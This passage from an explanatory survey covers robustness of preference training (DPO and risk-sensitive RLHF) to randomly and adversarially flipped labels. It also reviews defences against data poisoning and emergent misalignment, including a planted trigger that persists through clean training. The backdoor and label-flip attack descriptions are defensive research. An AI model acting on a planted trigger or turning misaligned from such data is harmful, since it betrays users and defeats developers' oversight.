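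For honest mistakes the theory is more complete. Most of it concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let y_w be the preferred answer and y_l the other, let π be the model in training and π_ref the model before this stage, and let β be a positive constant. DPO computes the margin

h = β [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ]

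and minimises the average of L(h) = −log σ(h). The margin grows as training moves probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If somebody flips the label, h changes sign, and training pushes the wrong way.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study labels that flip at random with a known probability ε below one half. They compare two corrections. Conservative DPO, an earlier proposal, hedges between the two possible labels:

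(1 − ε)·L(h) + ε·L(−h).

Their own robust DPO subtracts the second term instead, and rescales:

[(1 − ε)·L(h) − ε·L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

The robust loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. If a pair's true margin is h, the observed margin is h with probability 1 − ε and −h with probability ε. In the average, the L(−h) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(h) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

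Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and 20% of the labels are then flipped. The share of recorded labels that favour the refusal is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The results below assume many annotators and a model that can fit this comparison exactly.

| Labels and loss | Learned margin | Implied preference for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, DPO | 2.20 | 90% |
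| 20% flipped, DPO | 1.05 | 74% |
| 20% flipped, conservative DPO | 0.59 | 64% |
| 20% flipped, robust DPO | 2.20 | 90% |

Conservative DPO ends up farther from the truth than plain DPO, because it hedges against noise that has already weakened the signal. Robust DPO recovers the right answer but needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its error is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

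for n comparisons and a model with d parameters, assuming that the model is log-linear (its log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a constant). To match the bound for clean labels, the learner needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons at ε = 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset, robust DPO also withstood random flips better than the other two.

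The correction depends on knowing ε. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped when none are, robust DPO's target preference in the example above is 117%. No finite margin achieves that, so training keeps increasing the margin between the two answers. Annotators also make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality than when one is obviously better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes a loss in which the probability of a flip varies between examples.

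### An adversary with a limited number of flips

An attacker would flip the labels that matter most. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an adversary who can flip any K out of N labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes that comparison's gradient by a fixed vector whose length is

s = β · ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖,

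where ψ(x, y) is the list of features of answer y to prompt x. The length s is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the attacker can't disguise it by flipping. Their main defence removes the K comparisons with the largest s before training, without trying to work out which labels are false.

The attacker's remaining influence depends on δ, the largest s among the comparisons that are left. Yang and colleagues prove that surviving flips move the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), and that the missing comparisons add a bias of at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K largest values of s.

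Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, K is 100, and s is 0.15 for the top 100 comparisons and at most 0.05 for the rest. With no defence, the attacker can move the average gradient by up to 0.0015. After trimming, the remaining flips can move it by at most 0.0005, but trimming could add a bias as large as 0.002. The proven bound is therefore 0.0025, which is worse than with no defence. This bound can never be lower than S/N, the most the attacker could move the gradient with no defence. Trimming helps only if the removed comparisons resemble the others, so that the actual bias is small. Comparisons between a clear refusal and a fully harmful answer probably have a large s, and they may be the most useful for teaching safety. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on comparisons with large s.

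Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give comparisons less weight instead of removing them. Their learner acts in K episodes and receives one comparison after each, and an adversary who sees the true label may flip at most C of them. A comparison counts for less if it concerns a direction in which the learner's estimate is still poor, since a false label does the most damage there. The learner judges itself by its average reward in the worst share α of outcomes, which suits safety better than an overall average. Its total loss compared with the best policy, known as regret, is at most of order

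(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of reward features, and κ measures how clearly annotators' choices reflect differences in reward.

Each flip therefore raises the bound by an amount proportional to 1/α. The bound for a learner that optimizes for the worst 1% of outcomes is 100 times as sensitive to flips as the bound for one that optimizes for the average. But the second term doesn't grow with K, so the effect of a fixed number of flips, averaged over all the episodes, shrinks towards zero. Clean comparisons do dilute bad ones here, because the reward has only d unknown weights and later clean comparisons can correct an error in any weight that affects the learner's choices.

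Ni and Lai tested this in a small artificial task with 20 flips in 6,000 episodes. Weighting cut total regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. A method that assumed honest labels sometimes had lower regret than either, but at high levels of corruption its confidence range no longer contained the true reward. Neither this analysis nor that of Yang and colleagues covers a large neural network, which can learn a special response to a rare phrase.

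### What defences have achieved

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting labels considerably improved the performance of harmful-text classifiers based on the older language models BERT and GPT-2. For toxic comments, their method also reduced the human effort needed to find a given number of mislabeled examples by about 90%. Kumar and colleagues filtered their two datasets down to pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Presenting these pairs in order of difficulty reduced harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points. The baseline method also used the filtered data, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

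Mixing in good examples helps in some cases but not others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to harmful financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best. Wang and colleagues added correct answers to the same kind of question, and a majority of correct answers was enough to prevent misalignment from insecure code. Souly and colleagues always included one correct refusal in the fine-tuning data for every poisoned example, but the trigger still worked. Those refusals were for requests without the trigger, so they didn't contradict the planted behaviour. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* instead rewards refusal directly as part of fine-tuning.

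Training less can help as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the new task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate, an option when developers can't inspect intermediate versions, removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

A safety guarantee can hold despite bad training labels if it is checked on a clean sample. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a method that uses preference labels to score recorded behaviour, then certifies a selection of it with a separate clean sample. Flipping up to 30% of the preference labels made the scores worse, but the rate of false certificates stayed within the method's limit. The tests used simulated control tasks. To apply the method to a language model, a developer would first need a clean sample whose labels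 people agree on.

Retraining quickly reverses visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, although some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level.

Hidden triggers are more persistent. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger lost its effect slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They could measure the decline because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it has no direct way to tell when to stop training on clean data.
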